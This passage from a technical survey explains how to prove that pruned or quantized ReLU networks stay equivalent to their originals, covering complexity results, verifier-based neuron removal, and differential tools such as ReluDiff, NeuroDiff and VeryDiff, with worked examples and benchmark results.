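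The same reduction doesn't work for Top-1 equivalence, because a counterexample requires another class to score strictly higher, not just tie. In the 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues therefore first prove that verification remains NP-complete when all the constraints are strict inequalities. They then build two classifiers with two classes each. The first has the scores y + 1 and y − 1, where y is an output of N, so it always chooses the first class. The second has the scores d and −d, where d is the largest constraint value. Since d is negative exactly when every constraint holds, this classifier chooses the second class only at inputs that solve the verification problem, so the two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent exactly when no solution exists.

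For the example network and the question of whether its output can exceed 1.2, d is 1.2 − N(x). The second classifier changes its choice for x above 0.95, but the network that always chooses the first class does not.

Exact equality is also hard to decide, except for networks with one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) contains a proof that deciding whether two networks compute the same function on all inputs is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is at least two. Two networks are equal exactly when the network that computes their difference outputs zero everywhere. A counterexample is an on/off pattern of the neurons that occurs on a whole patch of inputs and on which the difference is not zero.

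*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes one way to see why it is hard to decide whether a network equals the zero function. One can turn a certain graph puzzle into a network with one hidden layer whose maximum is a known whole number M if the puzzle has a solution and at most M − 1 if it doesn't. Adding a ReLU neuron that subtracts M − ½ gives a network with two hidden layers whose output is zero everywhere exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether this network equals the zero function therefore solves the puzzle.

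Checking whether two networks with one hidden layer are exactly equal takes polynomial time. Each hidden neuron bends the function along one flat boundary, the inputs at which it switches on. One can group the neurons of the difference network by boundary, then check that the bends in each group cancel and that the remaining straight part is zero. Sälzer and Lange showed that proving an upper limit on such a network's output is still hard, so exact comparison is easier than verification here.

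These results imply that no method can quickly compare every pair of networks, unless NP-complete problems can also be solved quickly. Particular pairs may still be easy to compare, and a developer who prunes a network can choose changes that are easy to check.

### Deleting neurons only after a proof

A pruning tool can also guarantee equivalence by deleting a neuron only after proving that its removal doesn't change the network's behavior. Finding the smallest equivalent network this way is generally infeasible. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that exactly minimizing the number of hidden neurons is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. But a tool that stops early still produces an equivalent network, because it has proved each deletion separately.

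The method of Gokulanathan and colleagues, which confirmed that 4% of the neurons in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are inactive, has three steps:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and strike from the list of candidates every neuron that ever produces a nonzero value.
2. For each remaining candidate, ask a verifier whether any input in the region can make it nonzero. The tool includes only the layers up to that neuron, since later layers can't affect it, which keeps the queries small.
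3. Delete the neurons for which the verifier proved that no such input exists, along with any neurons that no longer feed into anything.

Such a neuron need not have small weights. In one of their examples, a neuron computes the difference between two others that always have the same value. All the weights have the same magnitude, so magnitude pruning would have no basis for removing the neuron, but a verifier can show that its output is always zero.

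In most of the 45 networks, the tool could delete 11 to 15 of the 300 hidden neurons. The most it could delete was 29, about 10%. The networks didn't need retraining, which would have voided the guarantee.

If a neuron fires on any of the 20,000 random inputs used for each network, it is not always off, so the tool keeps it. If it stays silent on all of them, the tool uses a verifier to check whether it is always off, whereas a data-based pruning rule would delete it without a proof. For 15 of these silent neurons, the verifier found an activating input that the random samples had missed. The tool kept those neurons, along with any whose queries timed out.

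Gokulanathan and colleagues also varied the 0.01 threshold in their queries on one network and removed almost the same neurons each time. Neurons in that network therefore tended to be either always off or capable of large values, which suggests but doesn't prove that the deleted neurons are exactly zero.

### Which neurons are redundant

*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) extends the method to neurons that do fire. Its basic step replaces a neuron's ReLU with a straight line, so the neuron computes only a weighted sum. The next layer's weights and biases can absorb this sum, which allows the neuron to be removed. The paper gives four criteria for when the replacement is acceptable, and they match the notions of equivalence above.

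| Type of redundancy | What has to hold on the whole region | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | The neuron is always off, or always on | Exactly equal |
| Forward | Replacing the ReLU changes some later values, but none from a certain layer on | Exactly equal |
| Relaxed | A straight line stays within a chosen tolerance of the ReLU | ε-equivalent, with a computed ε |
| Result-preserving | The network still chooses the same class for every input | Top-1 equivalent |

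The first neuron of the example network is phase-redundant because its input x is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x. As an example of forward redundancy, suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(x − 0.9) and passes it only to a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 0.2). On inputs from 0 to 1, y never exceeds 0.1, so the later neuron is always off. The earlier neuron switches on and off without affecting the output, so we can replace it with zero.

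Relaxed redundancy uses the line that minimises the largest error. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, that line is

u/(u − l) · z − l·u/(2(u − l)),

and its largest error is −l·u/(2(u − l)). The error is small whenever l or u is close to zero, which means that the neuron is almost always on or almost always off. The second neuron of the example has an input between −0.9 and 0.1, so the slope is 0.1 and the error is 0.045. Multiplied by the outgoing weight of 5, this is 0.225 at the output. Replacing both neurons by lines gives

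N′(x) = 1.5x − 0.225,

which has no hidden neurons left and stays within 0.225 of N for every x from 0 to 1. Its maximum is 1.275, so N never exceeds 1.275 + 0.225 = 1.5, and "at most 1.6" follows. Deleting the neuron outright, as data-based pruning did, gives an error of up to 0.5 and no warning that there is one.

Errors from several removals add up. Suppose earlier removals have changed a neuron's input by at most e₁, and the neuron's own line has an error of at most e₂. The slope of the line is below 1, so the earlier error cannot grow, and the neuron's output is off by at most e₁ + e₂. But between layers the weights multiply the errors, so the bound can grow quickly. The table shows the results on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each row includes the removals of the rows above it, except for the last three rows, which are alternatives.

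| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Proved bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 4% | 0 |
| Also always on | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

An error of 0.01 per neuron led to a proved bound of 525.1 at the output and allowed the tool to remove only 0.7% more of the neurons than the exact methods. Lahav and Katz consider these bounds far from tight, so the true differences are probably much smaller. But only the proved bound can justify transferring a proof to the original network, and a bound of 525.1 is of little use for that.

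Result-preserving redundancy lets the scores change as long as the top class stays the same. In one of Lahav and Katz's examples, the scores for an input are 1.3 and 0.3 before the removal and 1.0 and 0.6 afterwards, so the first class still has the highest score. To check this criterion or forward redundancy, they give the verifier two copies of the part of the network that follows the neuron, one with the ReLU and one with the line, and ask it for an input that violates the criterion. Such equivalence queries are coNP-complete in general, though here the two networks differ in only one place.

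Neurons that are redundant individually may not be redundant together. Suppose the score of A is the sum of two neurons that each compute ReLU(x), the score of B is 0.5x, and x runs from 0.1 to 1. Deleting either neuron reduces A's score to x, which is still higher than B's, but deleting both reduces it to zero. Conversely, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example in which two neurons cancel each other, so the network always outputs zero. Deleting both preserves the function, but deleting only one changes it, so a tool that tests neurons one at a time would keep both.

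Lahav and Katz therefore start with the set of neurons that pass individually and drop some from it until removing the rest no longer changes the class of any random input they test. They then verify the removal of the whole reduced set in one query, which succeeded on 75% of the input regions they tried.

### Smaller regions make more neurons redundant

Almost all the neurons of an ACAS Xu network switch somewhere in the full input region, which is why proofs justified removing so few. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 32,768 smaller regions, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each region. Together the copies replace the original. To evaluate an input, a program finds its region and runs that region's copy.

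The experiment began with a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which finds the highest and lowest value that each neuron's input can take. With a limit of 10 seconds per query, this step alone showed that on average 67.3% of the neurons in each region were always on or always off. The remaining steps were run on a random sample of 50 regions, with 100,000 random inputs per region and a four-hour limit on each query to the verifier Marabou. The full procedure removed 82.5% of the neurons on average (70.2% that were always on or always off and 12.3% that were result-preserving). Another 7.2% remained undecided because the verifier ran out of time.

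Most of the reduction came from the steps that take little compute. In the sample, 70.2% of the neurons were proved redundant, 68.5% by the solver alone. Random inputs showed that another 26.4% do switch. That left 5.1% for Marabou, which proved a further 1.7% of all neurons redundant. In some regions every neuron was removed and the network became a single linear function, while in another only 58% were removed.

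The paper gives time limits but no total running time. With two solver queries for each of 300 neurons, the first step could take up to 100 minutes per region, or about six years for all 32,768 regions on one machine. Most queries presumably finish well before their limit, and the regions can run in parallel. A single evaluation becomes faster, but the thousands of copies take far more memory than the original.

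Each simplified copy stands in for the original only on its own region, so proving a property of the original over the whole input space requires a proof for every copy. For copies that rely on result-preserving removals, the property must be about which class the network chooses. Dividing the input space is feasible only when there are few inputs, so it does not work for images. Lahav and Katz suggest dividing the values of a narrow intermediate layer instead, but they did not test this.

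## Computing a worst-case bound on the difference

Methods that prove each deletion safe before making it leave most of a network in place, and developers who prune or quantize in the ordinary way skip those proofs. A tool can still compute a discrepancy bound ε afterwards for the original network N and the modified network N′. Deciding whether a given ε holds is coNP-complete in general, so practical methods use the fact that N′ came from N and most of its weights are close to the old ones.

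### Why two separate bounds are not enough

The obvious method is to bound each network's output separately and subtract the ranges. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, show that this can give a very loose bound even for linear functions. Let N(x) = 2.1x and N′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs lie within ±2.1 and ±2, so this method bounds the difference by ±4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within ±0.1. A difference of 4.1 would need x = 1 in one network and x = −1 in the other, but both always receive the same input.

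The same happens with the example network N(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and its quantized version N′, whose first outgoing weight is 0.714 instead of 1. For x from 0 to 1, N lies between 0 and 1.5 and N′ between 0 and 1.21. Subtracting these ranges bounds N′ − N between −1.5 and 1.21, but the true difference is −0.286x, which lies between −0.286 and 0.

A better method joins the two networks into a product network, which takes one shared input and outputs N′(x) − N(x), and gives the result to an ordinary verifier. The name comes from program verification, where a product program runs two programs side by side so that a tool for single programs can prove a statement about both. Given enough time, a complete verifier could decide for any ε whether the difference stays within ε. In practice, the verifier has to approximate each neuron that can switch between on and off, and it approximates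 a neuron in N separately from its counterpart in N′, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

Paulsen and colleagues tested this by comparing networks with themselves, so the true difference was zero everywhere. ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which computes bounds without splitting, could not prove the claim however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second. They also worked through an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each, rounding the network's weights to whole numbers to get N′. The table gives the range each method proved for the difference in one pass.

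| Method | Proved range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals, subtracted | −25.76 to 22.93 |
| Product network | −21.36 to 19.13 |
| Both networks in lock-step (ReluDiff) | −0.53 to 6.81 |

A discrepancy bound plays a similar role for compression to the one translation validation plays for compilers. In translation validation, a checker runs after each compilation and proves that the output does the same as its source, so developers don't have to prove the compiler itself correct. The proof of a discrepancy bound likewise concerns only the original and compressed networks, so the developer need not trust the pruning tool or know how it chose the weights.

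### Following both networks layer by layer

Differential verification pairs each neuron of N with the neuron in the same position in N′ and tracks three things for each pair: the value z in N, the value z′ in N′, and the difference d = z′ − z. Both networks receive the same input, so every d is zero at the start. Suppose the connection to a neuron in the next layer has weight w in N and w′ in N′. Adding and subtracting w′z gives

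w′z′ − wz = w′·d + (w′ − w)·z.

Each incoming connection contributes the difference at the previous neuron multiplied by the connection's weight in N′, plus the change in that weight multiplied by the previous neuron's value in N. Adding up these contributions and the difference between the two biases gives the difference at the neuron before its ReLU.

In the small network above, the first hidden neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in N and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in N′, for x₁ from 4 to 6 and x₂ from 1 to 5. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the difference, N′ minus N, comes only from the weight changes. It equals 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The neuron's value before the ReLU ranges from −2.9 to 9.3 in N and from −2 to 10 in N′. Applying the ReLU to these ranges and then subtracting them would only bound the difference between −9.3 and 10.

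Loose bounds on N add little error to the bound on the difference. If a weight changed by 0.001 and the analysis estimates that z can reach 10 when it can only reach 3, the resulting error is 0.007. The analysis still has to track the values in N, but only roughly, which is the main reason to hope that bounding the difference takes less computation than verifying N itself.

The ReLU step uses the fact that ReLU never widens a difference or reverses its sign, so ReLU(z + d) − ReLU(z) always lies between 0 and d. Any tighter bound depends on whether each neuron in the pair is always on, always off, or able to switch within the region. Of the nine combinations, those that mirror each other share a row in the table.

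| State of the two neurons | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Both always off | 0 |
| Both always on | d, unchanged |
| One always on, one always off | The value of the neuron that is on, with a plus sign if it is in N′ and a minus sign if it is in N |
| One always off, one can switch | The output of the neuron that can switch, with the same rule for the sign |
| One always on, one can switch | Between 0 and d |
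| Both can switch | Between 0 and d |

The first hidden neuron of the small network can be on or off in both versions, so its difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and 1.1. The second is always on in both, so its difference of −0.6 to −0.4 passes through the ReLU unchanged.

In the last two rows the analysis loses precision, but never more than d. Analysing the networks separately loses precision in proportion to the values themselves, which are usually far larger than the differences between them.

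Lock-step analysis improves on the earlier norm bound, which multiplies the norms of whole weight matrices, by using the range of each neuron. When the weight 0.01 is pruned from the example network, rewritten as ReLU(x) + 500·ReLU(0.01x − 0.009), the norm bound on the difference is about 5. In lock-step, the second neuron of N′ is always off, while the input of its counterpart in N lies between −0.009 and 0.001. The difference after the ReLU is therefore between −0.001 and 0. Multiplying by the outgoing weight of 500 gives −0.5 to 0, which is the true range.

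Lock-step bounds can still grow with depth, partly because plain ranges do not capture the cancellation between positive and negative contributions in the real networks.

### Splitting the region

When the proved range is wider than ε, ReluDiff first runs both networks on some sample inputs. If their outputs differ by at least ε on any of these inputs, the claim is false and the tool stops. Otherwise it cuts the input region in two and analyses each half. For the functions ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) on −1 to 1, one pass bounds the difference by ±0.1. After a cut at zero, both neurons are off throughout the left half and on throughout the right half, and the bound shrinks to the exact range, −0.1 to 0.

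With many inputs, it matters a lot which one is cut. ReluVal cuts the input with the most influence on the output, estimated as the width of the input's range times the slope of the output along it. In one example in *ReluDiff*, x₁ has a range of width 1.5 and a slope of 1.1, and x₂ has a range of width 1 and a slope between −0.5 and 0. ReluVal's scores are 1.65 and 0.5, so it cuts x₁. But the slopes of N and N′ differ by only 0.1 along x₁, and can differ by as much as 1 along x₂. ReluDiff uses this difference in place of the slope, which gives scores of 0.15 and 1, so it cuts x₂.

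For one property of the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal checked more than 66 million pieces of the input region on the product networks, compared with about 66 thousand for ReluDiff. ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took over six hours and left eight unsettled.

The full comparison had 842 problems on 49 networks: the 45 for ACAS Xu, three for MNIST digits and one that recognises human activities from a phone's motion sensors. Paulsen and colleagues made each N′ by truncating the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and allowed 30 minutes per problem. ReluDiff proved 745 of the bounds, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly 322.

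This was an easy form of compression. A 16-bit number keeps about three significant digits, so N′ hardly differed from N, and the tolerances were loose, with ε set to 0.05 for ACAS Xu scores that run from −0.5 to 0.5. Even so, on the largest network, which has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved the bound for only 22 of 100 images when every pixel could change by 3 of its 255 grey levels. It also bounds the difference in only one chosen class's score per problem, so a property that compares two scores needs a bound for each.

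### Keeping the difference as a formula

ReluDiff is imprecise mainly because of what it does when both neurons of a pair can switch. Up to that point it can carry the difference along as a formula in the inputs, such as 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. At the ReLU it replaces the formula with two numbers, and nothing in later layers can cancel against it any more. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, replace the two numbers with two sloping bounds. If d lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the difference after the ReLU is at most

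(d − l)·u/(u − l)

and at least (d − u)·(−l)/(u − l).

In the paper's example, both inputs run from −2 to 2, so d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and ReluDiff would continue with that range. The sloping bounds are d/2 − 0.2 and d/2 + 0.2, which are half as far apart and still depend on the inputs.

NeuroDiff can also introduce a new variable x₃ for the difference of that pair after the ReLU and carry x₃, instead of its bounds, through the later layers. Suppose the next layers add x₃ along one path and subtract 0.9·x₃ along another, and x₃ lies within ±0.4. The bounds alone give a range of ±0.76 for the sum, but with the variable the sum is 0.1·x₃, which lies within ±0.04. Every added variable makes the matrices larger, and a variable introduced in a later layer displaces the earlier ones. NeuroDiff therefore adds variables for a limited number of neurons, starting with the earliest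 layers, because errors there have the most layers left to grow through.

| Method, on NeuroDiff's example network | Proved range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| With sloping bounds and a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Each improvement makes the other more effective. On the MNIST network with 4 × 1,024 neurons, with pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels, an upgraded ReluDiff proved an average ε of 3.80 in one pass. Adding only sloping bounds reduced this to 2.39, and adding only new variables reduced it to 3.77, but adding both reduced it to 1.30. This is still large for a network whose scores typically lie between −10 and 10. The real difference is probably much smaller, since N′ differs from N only by the truncation to 16 bits.

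On ACAS Xu, Paulsen and Wang tightened the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01. Their table lists 138 proofs for NeuroDiff and 91 for the upgraded ReluDiff, out of 143 problems. Their text gives the gain as 53 out of 142, which does not match the table. The size of the input region also matters. When 24 pixels of an MNIST image could take any value, NeuroDiff proved the bound for 99 of 100 images, while the upgraded ReluDiff proved it for one.

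### Rounded activations and missing neurons

Both tools assume that only the weights change. If the activations are quantized too, rounding adds an error of up to half a step at every neuron (1/8 with two fractional bits), which the next layer then multiplies. In a small example in *QEBVerif*, with inputs from a short list of whole numbers, the largest difference between N and N′ is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if the activations are rounded as well. A proof of ε = 0.05 for the version with only rounded weights would therefore not hold for the version that runs on a chip with integer arithmetic.

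QEBVerif handles this with a larger table of cases. A quantized neuron outputs zero for low inputs, increases with the input in the middle, and stays at the largest value its format can store for high inputs. The range of its input can cover any one of these three pieces, two neighbouring ones or all three, which makes six states. The original neuron has three states, so there are 18 combinations instead of nine.

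If the lock-step pass fails to prove the bound, QEBVerif writes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gives it to an exact solver. It adds the difference ranges from the failed pass as constraints, which speeds up the search. Because the program describes the rounding exactly, the method is complete as well as sound, although it may run out of time. Its developers tested it with 4 to 10 bits on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, and the exact solver settled many problems that the lock-step pass had left open. The bound covers only the whole-number inputs that the quantized network can receive. This is not a limitation for camera images, but the bound does not cover N's behaviour on real-valued inputs between those whole numbers.

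The lock-step method needs a partner for every neuron, but a pruned neuron has none in N′. VeriPrune, a 2024 method for pruned networks, replaces each deleted neuron with one whose incoming weights and bias are all zero. The replacement outputs zero on every input, so N′ still computes the same function. The difference for that pair is then minus the neuron's value in N. When the second neuron of the example network is deleted, the method gives a difference between −0.1 and 0 at that pair and between −0.5 and 0 at the output.

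### What a zonotope adds

Interval analysis tracks each neuron's range separately, so it loses how two neurons' values vary together. This is why it bounded ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) by 0 and 2, although the sum is always 1 for x from 0 to 1. A zonotope keeps the relation by writing every value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In this example one variable e₁ is enough, with x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁. The two terms are then 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and 0.5 − 0.5e₁, which sum to 1.

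Multiplying by weights and adding biases keeps this form and loses nothing. For a ReLU that can switch, the analysis uses a straight line plus a new variable for the error. The line is the one that Lahav and Katz used to replace a neuron. For ReLU(x − 0.9) it has a slope of 0.1 and an error of at most 0.045, which gives

0.005 + 0.05e₁ + 0.045e₂.

Now compare N with the version whose first weight is 0.714. If the analysis follows the networks separately, both use e₁, because they share the input, but each gets its own error variable. Subtracting the results gives

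N′ − N = −0.143 − 0.143e₁ + 0.225e₃ − 0.225e₂,

which lies between −0.74 and 0.45. This is better than the −1.5 to 1.21 from plain intervals, since the parts that depend on the input have mostly cancelled. The two error terms have not, even though the second neuron is identical in both networks.

Teuber and colleagues add a third zonotope, called a differential zonotope, to describe the difference. Their tool VeryDiff starts it at zero and updates it with the lock-step formula at every layer. In the example, the difference at both hidden neurons is zero and stays zero through the ReLU, so the output difference is −0.286·(0.5 + 0.5e₁), which gives the true range of −0.286 to 0. In six of the nine ReLU cases, the update adds no new error to the difference. In the other three, where both neurons can switch or one is on and the other can switch, it adds one variable per pair of neurons. If the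 resulting ε is too large, VeryDiff splits the input region in half, as ReluDiff does.

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks, some of them trained further afterwards, so the weights differed more from the originals than in the 16-bit experiments. The table shows how many ε-equivalences and how many counterexamples each tool found. NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, like VeryDiff, are made for comparing networks.

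| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | MNIST, proved | MNIST, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

On the ACAS Xu problems that both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 15. The corresponding factor on MNIST was over 500, but Teuber and colleagues warn that it may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining neuron bounds. The counts of solved problems don't have this weakness. Running VeryDiff with and without the third zonotope is a cleaner test of the idea, since everything else stays the same. VeryDiff certified about 15 times as many MNIST problems with the third zonotope as without it.

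NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so it was compared with VeryDiff separately. VeryDiff proved 169 bounds on ACAS Xu and 457 on MNIST, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

α,β-CROWN found many more counterexamples on MNIST, probably because it begins with a strong search for attacks. A developer who doubts that N′ is close enough to N would do well to run such a search first and keep the lock-step analysis for the pairs that survive it.

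### Where the method stops working

The analysis compares the two networks layer by layer, so they need the same number of layers. A shorter ReLU network can be padded with layers that pass every value on unchanged. But each of these would be compared with a layer of the other network that has very different weights, and the term (w′ − w)·z would be as large as the values. Equal depth therefore matters mainly as a sign that the two networks are similar. Networks with deleted layers usually lack this similarity to the original, as do most distilled students.

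**Similar weights in the same places.** Swapping two hidden neurons of a network, along with their weights, doesn't change the function it computes. Suppose N′ is the example network with its two neurons in reverse order. The true difference is zero. Lock-step analysis with plain ranges pairs ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − 0.9) and gets

- −4.5 to 4 from the first pair,
- −0.4 to 0.9 from the second,

which add up to ±4.9. Subtracting separate bounds would have given ±1.5, so a bad pairing can be worse than none. Ordinary pruning and quantization leave the neurons in order, but two networks trained separately for the same task have no natural pairing. Teuber and colleagues also point out that larger weight differences may reduce the advantage over general verifiers, as may the errors that build up over many ReLUs.

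Quantization seems to fit these conditions better than pruning. *MUC-G4* (2025) provides evidence from a related technique, which verifies a compressed network by reusing parts of the original network's proof. These parts are small sets of neuron on/off states that are enough to rule out a violation. More of them remained valid after quantization than one might expect, which suggests that the neurons mostly kept their states. Pruning made the two networks' neurons less similar than quantization did, and the search for a proof took longer. The overall speed was disappointing, as the developers acknowledge, partly because they used a conventional linear-programming solver instead of a specialised verifier.

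ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and QEBVerif handle fully connected ReLU networks. The largest network in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tests has 4,096 hidden neurons and about four million weights, while the 4-bit language models that people run on phones have billions of weights. Those language models also contain operations such as attention that multiply computed values by each other, and the simple formula with fixed weights does not hold for these operations. *QEBVerif* mentions an extension to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, but that method cannot split the region when its first bound is too loose.

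### Recent extensions

Work from 2026 mostly applies the method to new kinds of pairs. The formula also covers two different inputs to the same network. The weights are then identical, so the term (w′ − w)·z disappears, but the difference no longer starts at zero. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use this to prove that small changes to an input never turn one confident classification into another, for all inputs in a large region and not just near chosen examples. Their tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with a layer of 500 ReLUs and another with six layers of 50, on inputs with up to 561 numbers, while earlier tools for this property handled networks with about 15 ReLUs.

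These networks are still small. Athavale and colleagues also checked the core of their soundness proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The rules themselves are therefore unlikely to contain a mistake, but the tool that applies them could still have bugs.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also compares two runs of one network. It adds a node to the graph that the verifier analyses for the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs. The verifier can then combine lock-step reasoning with splitting on neuron states instead of inputs. For example, once it has fixed a neuron as off in both runs, the difference after the ReLU is zero, however large it was before. This could help with images, where narrowing the range of one pixel out of thousands achieves little.

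Another extension lets the two networks have different activation functions. Some methods for computing on encrypted data allow only additions and multiplications, so a network that runs on such data has to replace each activation function σ with a polynomial p. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to bound the resulting error. If the input to p is x and the input to σ in the original network is y, the difference between the outputs splits into two parts:

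p(x) − σ(y) = [p(x) − σ(x)] + [σ(x) − σ(y)].

Suppose a polynomial p replaces the activation function σ, and the two networks feed it inputs x and y. The difference in outputs, p(x) − σ(y), is the sum of p(x) − σ(x) and σ(x) − σ(y). The first part is at most the largest gap between p and σ on the range of inputs considered. The second is x − y times a number between the smallest and largest slopes of σ on that range, which are 0 and 1 for a ReLU. If the gap is at most 0.02 and x − y is within ±0.1, the outputs of a ReLU and its polynomial replacement are within 0.12 of each other. The polynomial may be far from σ outside the range, so the proof must also show that x stays inside it.

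For many compressed networks, even the best of these tools either proves an ε too large to be useful or runs out of time before proving any. Researchers then use the weaker notions of equivalence that exempt some inputs, as Teuber et al. and Li et al. do.

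## What can be guaranteed when the two networks do differ

Over a large input region, a pruned classifier and its original almost never assign every input the same class, so no tool can prove that they do. A classifier switches between two classes along a boundary where both have the same score. Almost any change to the weights moves this boundary, and the two networks then disagree on the inputs between its old and new positions. For the shifted copy in the earlier example, these were the inputs between 0.5 and 0.55.

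Researchers have tried four ways to handle differences between the two networks: limiting the claim to inputs that the original classifies confidently, making it for most inputs instead of all, catching disagreements while the system runs, or retraining the compressed network until the difference is small enough. How much a proof about one network implies about the other depends on which approach they choose.

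### Exempting inputs on which the original is unsure

A network's confidence is the softmax probability of the class it chooses. Teuber and colleagues call N′ δ-Top-1 equivalent to N on a region if both networks choose the same class for every input in the region that N classifies with confidence at least δ. The threshold δ is at least 0.5 and at most 1. Inputs near N's decision boundary are exempt because N's confidence on them is low.

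Verifiers for ReLU networks need linear constraints, but softmax is not linear, so Teuber and colleagues replace the condition on confidence with one on the scores. If zᵢ is the score of the chosen class, a confidence of at least δ means that e^zᵢ is at least δ times the sum of e^z over the scores z of all classes.

1. Moving the chosen class's own term to the left gives (1 − δ)·e^zᵢ ≥ δ·(the sum of e^z over the other classes).
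2. Every term in that sum is positive, so the inequality still holds with only one of them: (1 − δ)·e^zᵢ ≥ δ·e^zⱼ.
3. Dividing and taking logarithms gives zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.9, the chosen class must lead every other class by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The minimum lead is about 4.6 at δ = 0.99 and zero at δ = 0.5.

With two classes, the condition on the scores is equivalent to the condition on confidence. With more classes, the score condition from step 2 is weaker. For example, one of five classes can lead each of the others by 2.2 and still have a probability of only 0.69. A verifier that uses the score condition must then also prove agreement on some inputs with confidence between 0.69 and 0.9. This is sound because it proves more than necessary, but the verifier may report a counterexample on which N's confidence is below the threshold. The gap between the two conditions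 shrinks as δ approaches 1.

The gap also makes bounds on the difference between the networks useful. If a tool has proved that the lead of one class over another differs by at most r between N and N′, then a lead of at least 2.2 in N means a lead of at least 2.2 − r in N′, so N′ makes the same choice whenever r is below 2.2. A proved limit of 1.09 on the change in any single score is enough, since a lead can change by at most twice that. Plain Top-1 equivalence requires no minimum lead, so N may choose a class with a lead close to zero, and the bound then only shows that the lead in N′ is above −r.

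In the experiments, VeryDiff completed slightly fewer plain Top-1 proofs when it tracked the difference between the two networks. On one set of MNIST problems, it certified 1,401 with its differential zonotope, which bounds that difference, and 1,433 without it. On another set, the counts were 885 with it and 895 without it. The extra computation took time that the tool could otherwise have used to split the input region more finely.

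### Particle jets and rice grains

Teuber and colleagues tested δ-Top-1 equivalence on networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Networks that filter these events in real time have to be very small. The researchers trained four networks with 16 inputs, five classes and 40 to 160 hidden neurons, then made 40 pruned networks by removing 10% to 50% of the neurons and retraining briefly. For each pruned network, they tried five sizes of input region and eight thresholds from δ = 0.5 to δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, for a total of 1,600 queries limited to ten minutes each.

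VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. VeryDiff also found real counterexamples to 1,427 queries, so the claim was usually false even with the exemption. Some of these counterexamples are unsurprising, because 17 of the 40 pruned networks had lost much of their accuracy, falling from about 75% to below 60%. The other 23 stayed within about a point of their originals. At least 747 of the 920 queries on these 23 networks had counterexamples, even assuming that every query on the other 17 did.

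VeryDiff certified 73 queries even without the differential zonotope, so tracking the difference does not explain most of its lead over α,β-CROWN. Tracking the difference mattered more for speed, with speedups of up to 677 times at δ = 0.99. For one network, VeryDiff proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds, while the version without the differential zonotope had covered only 19% of the region after 600 seconds. In a second test, on networks that sort rice grains into two varieties, both versions certified 199 queries for networks that had only been pruned, and tracking the difference added 37. For networks retrained after pruning, it added only 8 to the 339 that both versions certified. Retraining changes more of the weights, and the speedups were largest when the weights of the two networks were close.

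Some of the certified guarantees cover very few inputs. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only ten of the 40 particle-jet networks. VeryDiff's guarantees were at least as good for all ten, but for three of them neither tool proved anything below δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. At that threshold, N must assign its chosen class about ten million times the probability of any other, which requires a logit lead of about 16.

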